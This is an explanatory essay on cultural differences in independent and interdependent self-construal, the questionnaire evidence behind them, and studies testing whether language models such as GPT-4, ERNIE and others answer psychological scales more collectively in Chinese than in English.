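# Cultural variation in cooperative preferences and how it appears in language model outputs

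## What self-construal is and how a language model could carry a culture

Self-construal is how people understand themselves in relation to others. People with an independent self-construal see themselves as separate from others and define themselves by their own traits, goals and choices. People with an interdependent self-construal see themselves as connected to others and define themselves by their relationships, roles and group membership. Psychologists have used this distinction since the early 1990s to explain why people in different societies reason, feel and get along differently. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants. These models learn from text written in many societies, and it is not obvious which society's habits their advice about a quarrel or a favour will reflect.

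A colleague presents a sales forecast at a meeting, and one listener notices a mistake. If she understands herself independently, her opinion is part of who she is, and she naturally voices it. To her, silence would be slightly dishonest, and the colleague can defend his figures. If she understands herself interdependently, she first considers her relationships with the people in the room, including whether the colleague is her senior, who else is listening, and how a public correction would affect people who must go on working together. She may nod now and mention the mistake over lunch. She wants the forecast corrected in either case, but an outsider could easily take the nod for agreement. In Social Science Space's *Shinobu Kitayama on Cultural Differences in Psychology* (2023), Kitayama, a social psychologist, observed that Americans tend to take a spoken "yes" as a report of what the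 speaker believes, while in many countries its meaning depends on the context.

### The theory of the two selves

Markus and Kitayama (1991), in *Culture and the Self*, argued that psychology had mistaken one local idea of the person for human nature. They accepted that people everywhere have a sense of their own body and of a private inner life, but argued that cultures differ in how much that inner life guides behaviour. An independent self consists mainly of abilities, opinions and wishes that stay the same across settings, and other people matter as a standard of comparison or as an audience. An interdependent self also has opinions and wishes, but the knowledge that guides behaviour is about the self with a particular person in a particular situation. People with an interdependent self therefore see holding their wishes in check as a sign of maturity, though an independent person might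 see it as weakness.

Markus and Kitayama located the independent view mainly in the United States and Western Europe, and the interdependent view in Japan and other Asian cultures as well as in Africa, Latin America and much of southern Europe. They meant these as tendencies of whole groups, and warned that the American prototype probably fits white middle-class men best. *Beyond the 'east–west' dichotomy* (Vignoles, Owe and colleagues, 2016) has since revised this division using seven dimensions.

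The theory predicts that people with interdependent selves pay more attention to others and tie their knowledge of a person to a situation. In one of the studies behind this prediction, Joan Miller asked Americans and Indian Hindus about a lawyer who took an injured passenger to hospital after a motorcycle accident and then left for court. The passenger died. Of the Americans' explanations, 36% referred to the lawyer's character and 17% to his circumstances, such as his duty to appear in court. Among the Indian respondents, the figures were 15% and 32%. In another study, Steven Cousins asked American and Japanese students to answer "Who am I?" twenty times. The Americans listed more traits ("I am optimistic") and the Japanese more concrete activities and roles. But when Cousins named a setting, such as home or school, the Japanese students used more trait words than the Americans did. A questionnaire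 given to two groups, or to a language model in two languages, could likewise show a difference that depends on how the questions are worded.

Markus and Kitayama separated emotions about one's own attributes and goals, such as anger and pride, from emotions that refer to another person, such as sympathy and shame. They expected people with independent selves to express, and perhaps feel, more anger and pride, and people with interdependent selves to express, and perhaps feel, more sympathy and shame. In one survey they cited, Japanese respondents reported anger mainly around strangers, while Americans and Western Europeans reported it mainly around people close to them.

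The predictions about motivation are the most relevant to the meeting. One is that interdependent people will feel less pressure to make their public words match their private beliefs. In a study by Sumiko Iwao, respondents judged how a father might react when his daughter brings home a partner of another race. In one option, he tells the couple he is in favour of the marriage but privately resolves never to allow it. Among Japanese respondents, 44% called this the best response. Only 2% of Americans agreed, and 48% called it the worst. Another prediction is that interdependent people will care less about feeling superior. American students estimated that on average only 30% of their fellow students surpassed them on various traits and abilities, while Japanese students usually estimated about 50%, the figure expected from an unbiased group.

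Much of this early evidence came from comparisons of students in two countries, and Markus and Kitayama noted that several of their explanations were untested. Kitayama and Salvador (2024), in *Cultural Psychology*, report that later experiments support the main contrasts between East Asians and European Americans, though Kitayama is not a neutral judge because he helped found the theory. The claim about self-enhancement has been the most disputed. When researchers asked people whether they were better than "average" others, both East Asians and Westerners said yes, and some researchers concluded that the wish to feel superior is universal. Others replied that the word "average" sounds negative, and that East Asians show less self-enhancement on other tests.

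### Interdependence, harmony, conformity and cooperation

Collectivism is the weight a society gives to the goals of groups, such as the family, over personal goals, but people often use the word for four other things. Interdependence is a way of defining oneself. Valuing harmony means preferring to keep relationships free of open conflict. Conformity means changing one's stated judgement or choice to match that of a group. Cooperation means giving up something of one's own to benefit others.

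The listener in the meeting could show any one of these without the rest. She might feel bound up with her team and so criticize the forecast before a client sees it. She might avoid conflict only because she fears for her job. She might accept the figure because everybody else has, or argue hard against it and then give up her evening to fix the colleague's spreadsheet.

Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues describe four regional forms of interdependence in *Varieties of Interdependence and the Emergence of the Modern West*, and only the East Asian form rests on avoiding conflict. In Arab societies people assert themselves to protect the in-group, in Latin America they express emotion to build closeness, and in South Asia they argue to settle differences. Yet on a widely used questionnaire, agreeing with "Even when I strongly disagree with group members, I avoid an argument" raises a person's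 interdependence score, so an Indian who debates hard on behalf of her family would score lower.

If both silence and argument can count as interdependence, the theory risks explaining any result. Kitayama and colleagues cite an experiment that partly answers this objection. Western and Arab participants listed either their differences from family and friends, to bring the independent self to mind, or their similarities, to bring the interdependent self to mind. Westerners then rated themselves more favourably after listing differences, and Arabs after listing similarities, so self-praise seems to have served different purposes in the two groups.

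People can maintain harmony because they want good relations or because they fear rejection. *Two faces of interdependence* (Hashimoto and Yamagishi, 2013) measured these motives separately. Japanese respondents scored higher than Americans on avoiding rejection but no differently on seeking harmony.

Conformity depends heavily on who makes up the group. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, a participant judged the length of lines after several strangers, secretly working for the experimenter, had all given the same wrong answer. Markus and Kitayama predicted that interdependent people might give way less often than independent people in this situation, because strangers are outside the group whose wishes matter to them. Collectivism is also separate from strict social norms. Kitayama and Salvador point to Latin American societies that are strongly collectivist but have loose norms.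 Individualists, who put personal goals first, can also conform in what they feel. In a study that Kitayama and Salvador describe, people in individualist countries matched their nation's typical emotions more closely than people elsewhere did.

Self-construal is even more loosely linked to cooperation. Markus and Kitayama wrote that interdependent people direct their care chiefly at the in-group and expect it to be returned. This care can be sincere. In a study they cite, respondents from a collectivist culture said, even in private, that a demanding good deed such as visiting a friend in hospital would be enjoyable, whereas respondents from an individualist culture said so only in public. Kitayama and Salvador note that people in collectivist societies generally have less trust in people at large, and that Americans often help others a great deal. They add that East Asians watch for sabotage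 by members of their own group far more than European Americans do. Researchers therefore cannot use a game with an anonymous stranger to measure interdependence, or predict how people will play it from an interdependence questionnaire alone.

Researchers usually treat independence and interdependence as separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a person can score high on both or low on both. *Narcissism in independent and interdependent cultures* (Jauk, Breyer and colleagues, 2021) follows this practice.

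### How a language model could pick up a culture

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During the first stage of training, a computer uses enormous amounts of text to adjust these numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. If the text includes thousands of Japanese advice columns about difficult bosses, a model that has captured what those columns usually recommend will predict their next words better. The numbers therefore come to encode the pattern of advice along with the grammar, without anyone having to teach it explicitly.

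A cultural habit learned from Japanese text may not stay confined to Japanese answers. English makes up a large share of most training collections, and models partly share internal representations across languages, so a habit learned from English text could also appear in a Japanese answer. Language is also a poor proxy for culture. Spanish text comes from both Madrid and Mexico City, much English text comes from people in India or Nigeria, and translated books and web pages retain assumptions from the society where they were written. People who write online are also an unrepresentative sample of any society.

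Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Typically they train it on examples of good answers, then have people or other models compare several answers and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. The examples and rating instructions reflect their writers' ideas of what a polite or honest answer looks like. If developers apply one set of preferences in every language, post-training could shrink differences the model had learned from the original text. It could also make the model agreeable in every language. Such a model might avoid contradicting anyone and score high on harmony without having learned any particular culture's view of the self.

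A model can answer the same question differently each time because it assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a model asked to rate a statement from 1 to 7 gives a probability of 30% to "4", 60% to "5" and 10% to "6", its answers over many repetitions will average 4.8, with some scatter. Developers and researchers can increase or decrease the randomness with a setting called temperature. The scatter comes from repeated draws by one program, so there is no reason to expect it to match the disagreement among a thousand people. Small changes in the wording or in the order of the answer options can also change the average.

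Researchers look for culture in these answers in two main ways. One is to change the prompt language, for example by asking the model the same question in Chinese and in English, and compare the answers. This shows what an ordinary user of each language would get, but an imperfect translation can create a difference by itself. The other is to keep the language fixed and assign a country persona, an instruction to answer as a person from a named country. A persona draws on everything the training text contains about that country's people, including what foreigners have written about them, so the answers may follow a stereotype more closely than any real population. A model might respond strongly to a persona but barely to a change of language.

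### Reproducing, averaging and distorting a difference

Judging a model requires comparing the human gap, which is the difference between two cultural groups on some measure, with the model gap, which is the difference between the model's answers under the two matching languages or personas. A model *reproduces* the human difference if its gap has the same direction and about the same size, and its answers are at similar levels to the groups' answers. It *averages* the groups if its gap is near zero and its answers lie between theirs. It *distorts* the difference if it exaggerates or reverses the gap, gives one culture's answers under every language or persona, gives answers outside the human range, or varies far less in its answers than people do.

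The following example is invented. People in group A average 4.0 on a 7-point scale of interdependence and people in group B average 5.0, so the human gap is 1.0. Researchers gave six models the same scale in both groups' languages.

| Invented model | Answers in A's and B's language | Model gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 and 5.0 | 1.0 | Reproduces |
| 2 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 0 | Averages |
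| 3 | 3.0 and 6.0 | 3.0 | Distorts: triples the gap |
| 4 | 5.0 and 4.2 | −0.8 | Distorts: reverses the gap |
| 5 | 4.0 and 4.0 | 0 | Distorts: gives A's answers everywhere |
| 6 | 4.0 and 5.0, with almost no spread | 1.0 | Distorts: lacks human variety |

Models 2 and 5 have the same gap and differ only in their levels. People in group B would find model 5 foreign, while model 2 is half a point off for everyone. Levels also matter when the gap is correct. A model that answered 6.0 and 7.0 would have the correct gap of 1.0 but sit well above both groups.

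Whether a gap of one point is large depends on how much people within each group differ. Cohen's *d* expresses this by dividing the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation:

*d* = (average of B − average of A) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.25 in both groups. Then *d* = 1.0 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, which is a large effect by a common rule of thumb (0.5 is medium and 0.2 small). The groups still overlap a good deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from B will score higher than a randomly chosen person from A about 71% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the same one-point gap would give a *d* of only 0.4.

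Model 3 has a *d* of 2.4 and model 4 a *d* of −0.64 when measured against the human spread. Suppose model 6 answers 4 almost every time in one language and 5 almost every time in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing the gap by the human spread gives the correct *d* of 0.8, but dividing it by the model's own spread gives 10, even though the model's averages match the human ones exactly. A very large *d* in a study of models may therefore come from answers that barely vary, and readers need the raw averages and standard deviations to tell whether it does.

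## Questionnaire evidence on the self and harmony in people

Most of the evidence on self-construal in different countries comes from people's descriptions of themselves. Researchers usually collect these with a questionnaire that the psychologist Theodore Singelis published in 1994. In *The Measurement of Independent and Interdependent Self-Construals*, Singelis argued that one person can hold both an independent and an interdependent image of the self, so he scored the two separately.

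The questionnaire has 24 statements, 12 for each image, and respondents rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). UBC Sauder's *Self Construal*, a short guide to the scale, gives as examples having no trouble speaking up in class (independence) and respecting the authority figures one deals with (interdependence). Other statements concern enjoying being different and being the same person at home as at school (independence), and giving up one's own interests for the group and staying in a group that needs one even when unhappy there (interdependence). Researchers average the ratings for each image separately. Some use a longer version with 15 statements per image, which SPARQtools' *Self Construal Scale* (2022) reproduces.

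Agreeing with a statement always raises one of the two scores, because neither half of the questionnaire contains reverse-scored statements. A person who tends to agree with statements in general will therefore score high on both halves, and this tendency differs between countries.

The Twenty Statements Test, an older method that the sociologists Manford Kuhn and Thomas McPartland introduced in 1954, does not use ratings. A person completes the sentence "I am ..." twenty times, and coders sort the answers into categories such as traits ("I am patient"), roles and memberships ("I am a daughter", "I am a Buddhist") and activities. Researchers then compare the average share of answers in each category between groups. A habit of agreeing cannot affect the result, but the coders' decisions can, because an answer such as "I am the one who argues with my sister" could count as a trait, a role or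 an activity. The answers also depend on the setting people have in mind. Steven Cousins found that Japanese students used more trait words when he specified a setting.

### How far Americans differ from everyone else

Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002), tested the belief that Americans are unusually individualist and unusually low in collectivism. They combined 83 studies from 1980 to 1999 that used rating scales to measure either quality. Fifty of the studies compared Americans or Canadians with people in other countries, and 35 compared European Americans with other Americans (two did both). More than 80% of the 83 studies used undergraduates as participants.

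The studies used 27 different scales, so the three psychologists also sorted the scales' statements by content. Most individualism scales had statements about personal independence, and most collectivism scales had statements about duty to the group. Their other content varied a good deal. For example, only 57% of the collectivism scales mentioned harmony.

The table gives some of the pooled differences as Cohen's *d*. A positive number means the North Americans scored higher, so the theory predicts positive numbers in the first column and negative ones in the second.

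| Compared with | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| India | 0.29 | −0.56 |
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| South Korea | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| China | 0.46 | −0.66 |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | −1.06 |

China and Taiwan fit the theory well, but Japan and South Korea, which supplied much of the research on culture and the self, do not. Americans scored slightly higher than the Japanese on collectivism, and no differently from Koreans. The Japanese figure rests on 17 comparisons, and poor measurement does not easily explain it. If weak scales were hiding greater collectivism in Japan, scales whose items correlate well with one another should reveal it, but the Americans' lead was larger on those scales (0.12) than on the weaker ones (0.01).

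The results also depended heavily on which statements a scale contained. Americans scored 0.49 above the Japanese on individualism scales that included statements about being unique, but 0.66 below them on scales that did not, so the average of 0.25 does not represent either kind of scale.

Comparisons within the United States raised more doubts. African Americans scored 0.31 higher than European Americans on individualism and about the same on collectivism. Latino Americans and the combined Latin American samples both matched European Americans on individualism but scored higher on collectivism. Across 46 countries, a large gap with the United States on individualism did not predict a large gap on collectivism, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

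Fiske (2002), in *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, took these results as a challenge to the concepts themselves, since small changes in the scale or the sample led to very different conclusions. That is a fair reading of the Japanese results, but it is less convincing for the Chinese ones, because Americans scored lower on collectivism than Chinese respondents whatever the scales covered, although the size of the gap varied widely.

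### The dispute over Japan

In 1999, the Japanese psychologists Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka reviewed studies that compared Japanese and Americans directly, including experiments on conformity and cooperation as well as questionnaires. They found no sound support for what they called the common view, that the Japanese are more collectivist. The main exception was Geert Hofstede's survey of employees of one multinational company, in which the United States scored 91 for individualism and Japan 46. Hofstede asked workers how much they valued things such as personal time, job security and training, and Takano and Osaka doubted that the answers measured individualism.

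The best-known answer to such findings came from Steven Heine and colleagues, who argued in 2002 that people rate themselves against the people around them. When asked whether she puts her group first, a woman in Osaka compares herself with her neighbours and colleagues, and a woman in Ohio does the same with hers. If each is typical of her country, both may choose "4", even if the countries differ greatly. Heine and colleagues called this the reference-group effect.

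They supported it in three ways. People who knew both cultures well judged East Asians to be more collectivist than North Americans, although self-ratings did not show this. When the researchers told participants which group to compare themselves with, the expected differences grew. People from different cultural backgrounds living in one country, who presumably share a standard of comparison, differed more than people living in different countries.

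The reference-group effect is probably real, but it does not settle the dispute. The knowledgeable judges may have held the same common view that Takano and Osaka were questioning. The effect should also shrink the gap between Americans and Chinese people, yet that gap is large on the same kind of scale. Oyserman and colleagues did not find larger gaps within the United States, where people might share a standard. European and Asian Americans differed by only 0.24 on individualism, about the same as Americans and Japanese, though Asian Americans may have become more like their neighbours. The effect also applies to ratings, while Takano and Osaka had relied partly on people's behaviour in experiments.

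Later questionnaire results still match the predicted pattern only in part. Moza, Lawrie and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Forms of Independence Are Created Equal*, gave the 30-statement Singelis scale to 736 students in four countries. The Americans averaged 4.91 on independence and the Japanese 4.26, a large difference in the predicted direction (*d* of about 0.9). But the Americans also scored higher on interdependence, 4.88 to 4.62 (*d* of about 0.4), which is the opposite of the prediction. Romania, which counts as collectivist with a score of 30 on Hofstede's individualism index, had the highest independence score, 5.08.

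The expected pattern can be tested by comparing each group's independence and interdependence scores. The Americans' two scores were almost equal, while the Japanese scored 0.36 higher on interdependence than on independence. A general reluctance to agree would lower both Japanese scores and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the scores fits the theory better than their levels do. The subtraction does not remove the reference-group effect, because a Japanese student may judge herself by a strict local standard on interdependence and a lenient one on independence.

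### Seven ways of being independent

Vignoles and colleagues thought that researchers had settled on two scores too early. They also objected that whenever a predicted difference between East and West failed to appear, psychologists blamed the sample or the scale, so no result could count against the theory. They started with 62 statements, drawn from earlier scales or newly written, including many that reversed the meaning of an existing one. They gave these to 2,924 students in 16 countries, including Ethiopia, Lebanon, Colombia and Estonia.

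To correct for students' tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, the researchers subtracted each student's average rating from that student's answers. They then looked for statements whose ratings tended to rise and fall together among people in the same country. They found seven groups, each contrasting one way of being independent with one way of being interdependent.

| Part of life | Independent end | Interdependent end |
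|---|---|---|
| Defining oneself | Being different | Being similar |
| Experiencing oneself | Keeping one's feelings separate from others' | Sharing in others' feelings |
| Making decisions | Deciding for oneself | Being open to influence |
| Looking after oneself | Relying on oneself | Depending on others |
| Moving between settings | Staying the same | Varying with the company |
| Communicating | Expressing oneself | Keeping harmony |
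| Facing a conflict of interests | Putting oneself first | Putting others first |

Nobody can be at both ends of one row, since relying more on oneself means depending less on others, but people can combine positions on different rows in any way. For example, a man may insist on deciding for himself, share his family's sorrows, and behave quite differently at work and at home. On the Singelis scale he might get two middling scores that reflect none of this.

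The first study included no country in North America or East Asia. The second covered 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries, among them Japan, China and the United States. Where practical, Vignoles and colleagues sampled several groups within a country, such as Baptist and Orthodox Georgians. They shortened and simplified the statements, and respondents now rated how well each described them from 1 to 9. To reduce the reference-group effect, the instructions encouraged respondents to compare the statements with one another instead of comparing themselves with other people.

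The seven-dimension model fitted the new answers well, scoring 0.92 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and values above about 0.90 are acceptable. A model with a single dimension from independence to interdependence scored 0.51, and one with two separate scores, as in the Singelis scale, reached 0.52.

Shinobu Kitayama and colleagues had suggested that whole cultures might still lean towards either independence or interdependence, even if individuals were independent in some respects and interdependent in others. In a study of four countries, they had found Americans the most independent and Japanese the most interdependent across five tasks, although a person's result on one task did not predict their result on another. If cultures do lean one way, a society at the independent end of one dimension should usually be at the independent end of the other six. Vignoles and colleagues tested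 this directly with 55 groups. Almost half of the correlations between the dimensions were negative, so a society's position on one dimension is a poor predictor of its general independence.

They found part of the contrast between North America and East Asia that Markus and Kitayama had described. Societies elsewhere combined forms of independence and interdependence in ways that varied with their individualism, economic development and religious heritage, such as Catholic, Muslim or Buddhist. Latin America is the clearest exception to the East–West picture. In a 2022 review, Kuba Krys and colleagues concluded that Latin American societies hold collectivist values at least as strongly as East Asian ones, yet favour most forms of independent selfhood at least as strongly as Western ones. Oyserman and colleagues similarly found that people in many Latin American countries scored above Americans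 on both individualism and collectivism.

The seven dimensions rest on much broader evidence than the two scores did, but the samples do not represent whole populations. Many participants came through the social networks of students and researchers. The US participants were 92 adults from around Colorado Springs and 122 Hispanic adults from Miami. Vignoles and colleagues dropped nine other groups whose data contained duplicated cases. The study provides better evidence that independence takes several forms than for the exact position of any one country.

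### The Mediterranean and China

Mediterranean societies fit the East-West contrast poorly. In an earlier study, Ayse Uskul and colleagues found that Mediterranean students reported more pride and anger, relative to feelings such as closeness and shame, than students in East Asian or English-speaking countries. They also drew themselves larger than their friends in a diagram. Both results seem to reflect an independent sense of self. But the same students were more likely to remember events as an onlooker would have seen them, which suggests they paid close attention to other people's opinions.

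Uskul and colleagues suspected that honour could explain the mixture. Where honour matters, a person's worth depends partly on a reputation that others can damage, so people benefit from both asserting themselves and watching how they appear. Researchers contrast honour with "face", a worth that others grant to people who fulfil their roles, and with "dignity", a worth that everyone has and cannot easily lose.

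Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mediterranean Societies "Cultures of Honor?"*, tested whether the region shares one culture of honour, using 2,942 students in 11 societies and 5,471 adults in 14. They asked participants what they valued and what people in their society valued. Participants in the Middle East and North Africa rated the importance of honour in their societies highest, followed by those in south-eastern Europe. Participants in Spain and Italy rated it no higher than those in East Asia or the English-speaking countries did, so the Mediterranean does not have one culture of honour.

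The students' beliefs about their society's values accounted for several of the differences that Uskul and colleagues found, but their personal values did not. Asking about "people here" in a questionnaire can therefore reveal something that asking about "me" misses, although people may be wrong about what their neighbours value.

Independence can vary considerably within a single country. In China, Thomas Talhelm and colleagues found that Han Chinese people, the country's majority, were more independent if they came from northern regions that traditionally grew wheat than if they came from southern regions that grew rice. People from wheat regions also tended to draw themselves larger than their friends, as Americans do. Rice paddies need shared irrigation and a lot of labour, so neighbours had to coordinate, and Talhelm's theory is that these habits persisted after most people had left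 farming.

Stojcic, Wei and Ren (2020), in *Historical Sustenance Style and Social Orientations in China*, extended the argument to herders, who moved about and depended less on neighbours. They gave the 24-statement Singelis scale to Han students and to students from the Mongolian minority, whose ancestors were nomadic herders. All the students answered in Mandarin.

In the first sample, from universities in Beijing, the Mongolian students averaged 4.92 on independence and the Han students 4.55. The Han students came from all over China, so the gap might have reflected differences between north and south. Stojcic and colleagues therefore repeated the study with students who all came from Inner Mongolia, and the gap was slightly larger, 4.92 to 4.47 (*d* of about 0.7). In both samples, the Mongolian students also drew themselves larger relative to their friends. Mongolian parents were less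 likely to choose common names for their babies.

The two groups did not differ reliably on interdependence in either sample. The Mongolians were more independent without being less interdependent, which supports Singelis's decision to score the two separately. This result does not prove that herding was the cause, since the groups also differ in history, religion and minority status, and the Han students in Inner Mongolia were considerably richer. But a single average for "Chinese speakers" hides the difference between these students, who came from the same region and answered in the same language yet differed almost as much as American and Japanese students did in the study by Moza and colleagues.

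### Two reasons for keeping harmony

Kwok Leung, a social psychologist in Hong Kong, and his colleagues argued in 2002 that people keep harmony for two reasons. Some want to build a good relationship, which Leung called harmony enhancement. Others want to keep a relationship from breaking down because they would lose something if it did, which he called disintegration avoidance.

Suppose two managers disagree about a budget. A manager who wants a better relationship (harmony enhancement) may raise the matter over dinner and work through it, since an unspoken grievance would spoil the friendship. One who only fears a breakdown (disintegration avoidance) may say nothing, because she will need the other's signature next month. The first motive can therefore lead to more open disagreement and the second to less. Both can be strong in the same person.

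Leung and colleagues later developed a questionnaire that distinguished the two motives in both Chinese and Australian respondents. Hashimoto and Yamagishi drew a similar distinction when they compared Japan and the United States, and found that the countries differed in avoiding rejection but not in seeking harmony. If that result holds more widely, the quietness that Western observers notice in Japanese meetings has more to do with the consequences of giving offence than with a stronger desire for harmony.

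General questionnaires do not measure promoting harmony separately from avoiding conflict. On the Singelis scale, agreeing that harmony in one's group is important raises the interdependence score, and so does avoiding arguments. The seven-dimension questionnaire measures harmony more narrowly. Vignoles and colleagues dropped a statement about trying to maintain harmony among the people around one because it was only weakly related to the others on its dimension. Of the three statements they kept, two are about showing or hiding one's feelings, and the third is about speaking one's mind even when it is inappropriate. A high "harmony" score on that questionnaire therefore indicates restraint, and a person who works actively at good relations may not score high.

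The blurring may help to explain an odd result in the comparisons by Oyserman and colleagues. Chinese people scored 0.98 above Americans on collectivism scales that included statements about harmony, but only 0.23 above on scales that did not. Japanese people scored 0.13 below Americans on scales with harmony statements and 0.30 above on scales without them. Oyserman and colleagues concluded that Americans' lower regard for group harmony was central to their lower collectivism, but the Japanese results do not support this. Japanese respondents may have judged their own efforts at harmony by a demanding local standard, or they may value harmony no more than Americans do and only avoid conflict more. The scales also differed in other content, so harmony may not be the whole explanation.

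### What self-report can establish

Self-report scales measure how people describe themselves, which can depend on the language they answer in and whom they compare themselves with. A difference between groups is more credible when it appears in several samples and also in a task without ratings, as the Mongolian students' independence did. It is less credible when it depends on which statements the scale includes, as with individualism in Japan.

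Statistical checks solve only some of the problems. Researchers can test whether the statements on a scale relate to one another in the same way everywhere, and Vignoles and colleagues found that theirs did across six world regions. But if everyone in Japan rates themselves half a point lower on every interdependence statement because the local standard is high, the statements will still relate to one another as they do elsewhere, and the half-point will look like a real difference between Japan and other countries.

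This complicates the use of such scales with language models. A model has no compatriots to compare itself with, and much of what it has learned about Japan may come from texts that describe the Japanese as interdependent. If a model scored higher on interdependence in Japanese than in English, the result would agree with Markus and Kitayama's theory but reverse the gap that Moza and colleagues found between Japanese and American students.

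## Psychological scales answered by models in Chinese and English

China and the United States are a good pair for testing whether language changes a model's answers, because Americans score lower than Chinese people on collectivism regardless of what the scale covers. In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, June 2025), Lu, Song and Zhang gave the same psychological measures in Chinese and English to OpenAI's GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) and ERNIE 3.5 (ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205), from the Chinese company Baidu. They collected 100 answers to each measure in each language, starting afresh every time so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

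### A shift towards interdependence in Chinese

Four of the measures concerned what Lu and colleagues call social orientation, the priority a person gives to the self or to the group. Three were rating scales with 21 statements in total, according to Sun and Wang (2025) in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* gives two examples, one about respecting the group's decisions and one about staying with the group in hard times. In the fourth, the model chose the pair of circles that best showed a person's relationship with family, friends, relatives or colleagues. The pairs ranged from completely separate to almost entirely overlapping. Both models gave more collectivist ratings and chose circles that overlapped more in Chinese than in English.

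Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, quotes Zhang and Lu as saying that the effects are medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. They were describing the study as a whole, so their description does not show whether the circles moved more than the ratings did.

In their abstract and in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Lu and colleagues start from the finding that Chinese people are more interdependent than Americans and report that the models' answers differ in the same direction. They do not compare the size of the model gap with that of the human gap. The description "medium to large" does not provide that comparison, because a model's repeated answers may vary far less than people's answers do. The models could therefore be reproducing the human difference or exaggerating it several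 times over.

Three further tasks measured thinking style, and the results again followed the pattern psychologists report for people. The models' answers in Chinese attributed behaviour more to circumstances and less to personality than their answers in English. In Chinese, the models also less often accepted absurd conclusions that followed logically, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and all things made of plants are healthy. They also gave higher probabilities to change, for instance that two fighting kindergarteners would one day become lovers.

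Lu and colleagues then tested whether the difference carried over to practical advice by asking GPT to choose between two insurance slogans, "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance" and "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance". GPT leaned towards the family slogan in Chinese and the individual one in English. The results were similar for other products, including toothbrushes. This is the finding closest to everyday use, but it could also reflect good advice. Someone who asks for a slogan in Chinese probably wants to sell to Chinese customers, and the family slogan may work better in that market.

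In the last test, Lu and colleagues added a country persona, "You are an average person born and living in China," to an English prompt, and the models' answers moved close to those they gave in Chinese. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. It shows that models can give the more interdependent answers without Chinese text. Chinese text may work in the same way as the added sentence, as a hint about whose opinion to give.

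A tendency to agree with everything could also produce part of the result. Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, asked an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to rate eight individualist and nine collectivist statements from 1 to 9, repeating each one 100 times. They were mainly interested in personas, but they also report the averages without one:

| Prompt language | Individualism | Collectivism |
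|---|---|---|
| English | 7.00 | 7.37 |
| French | 6.67 | 7.08 |
| German | 7.75 | 7.54 |
| Chinese | 7.66 | 7.54 |
| Japanese | 7.89 | 7.74 |
| Korean | 7.46 | 8.06 |

Switching from English to Chinese raised the model's agreement with collectivist statements by 0.17 and with individualist ones by 0.66. The model would have seemed more collectivist in Chinese if it had been given only the collectivist statements. Its German answers were almost identical to its Chinese ones, although Germans and Americans barely differ in collectivism or individualism. Only Korean raised collectivism more than individualism. GPT-4 may have behaved differently. A tendency to agree more with statements in Chinese cannot explain why GPT-4 chose circles that overlapped more, so the circle task is the strongest of Lu and colleagues' four results on the self.

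### Sun and Wang's replication

Sun and Wang suspected that Lu and colleagues' findings depended on the two models tested and the small number of questions. In October 2025 they reported tests of eight newer models, four from American companies (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four from Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B). Lu and colleagues had not released their test questions, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones based on published scales and examples. They used 30 to 60 questions in each main experiment, while Lu and colleagues had mostly used 4 to 12 per task. They also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers nearly the same each time, and required a short justification for every answer.

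Each gap in the table is the Chinese result minus the English result. The last column lists the models for which Sun and Wang found a statistically significant gap, except in the circle task, which was too small to test.

| Original task | Sun and Wang's version | Average gap | Models with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three social-orientation scales | 60 items on whether a situation will improve, rated 0 to 1 | 0.005 | DeepSeek 0.025, Qwen 0.015 |
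| Causes of behaviour | 30 stories with four statements each, rated 1 to 7 | 0.023 | Qwen 0.567, GPT −0.183, ERNIE −0.175 |
| Logic against intuition | 30 arguments, yes or no | 0 | None |
| Expectation of change | 30 predictions about relationships, rated 1 to 7 | −0.004 | GPT 0.23, Kimi −0.30 |
| Overlapping circles | 4 picture items | Not tested | ERNIE |

Language made almost no difference on average across the eight models. Claude, Gemini and Grok showed no significant gap in any experiment. The only sizeable effect was in Qwen's answers about the causes of behaviour (*d* = 0.54), and GPT and ERNIE shifted slightly in the opposite direction on the same task. Sun and Wang concluded that the original "cultural tendencies" came from particular models and tasks.

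Sun and Wang sent their criticisms to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which rejected them. In the reply they quote, the journal wrote that the comment did not clarify the original study further or challenge its conclusions fundamentally enough. They then posted the paper publicly. Some of their criticisms are hard to dismiss, because nobody can check questions that are not public, and the published scales may have been in the models' training text. But their own experiments test the original claim only weakly.

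The biggest problem is with the experiment in the first row of the table, which Sun and Wang describe as a better replication of the three scales about the self and the group. In their printed example, two people are in conflict, and the model estimates how likely their relationship is to improve. Whether a person expects a quarrel to end doesn't necessarily show whether they put the group before the self. The experiment also had a neutral version and a "change-framed" version, which added a reminder that people often grow and adapt. The reminder raised scores by 0.165, about thirty times the average effect of language. This shows that the models' answers could change, but it shows nothing about collectivism. The only test of interdependence left in the replication is the four-item circle task, in which ERNIE did respond to language as Lu and colleagues had reported.

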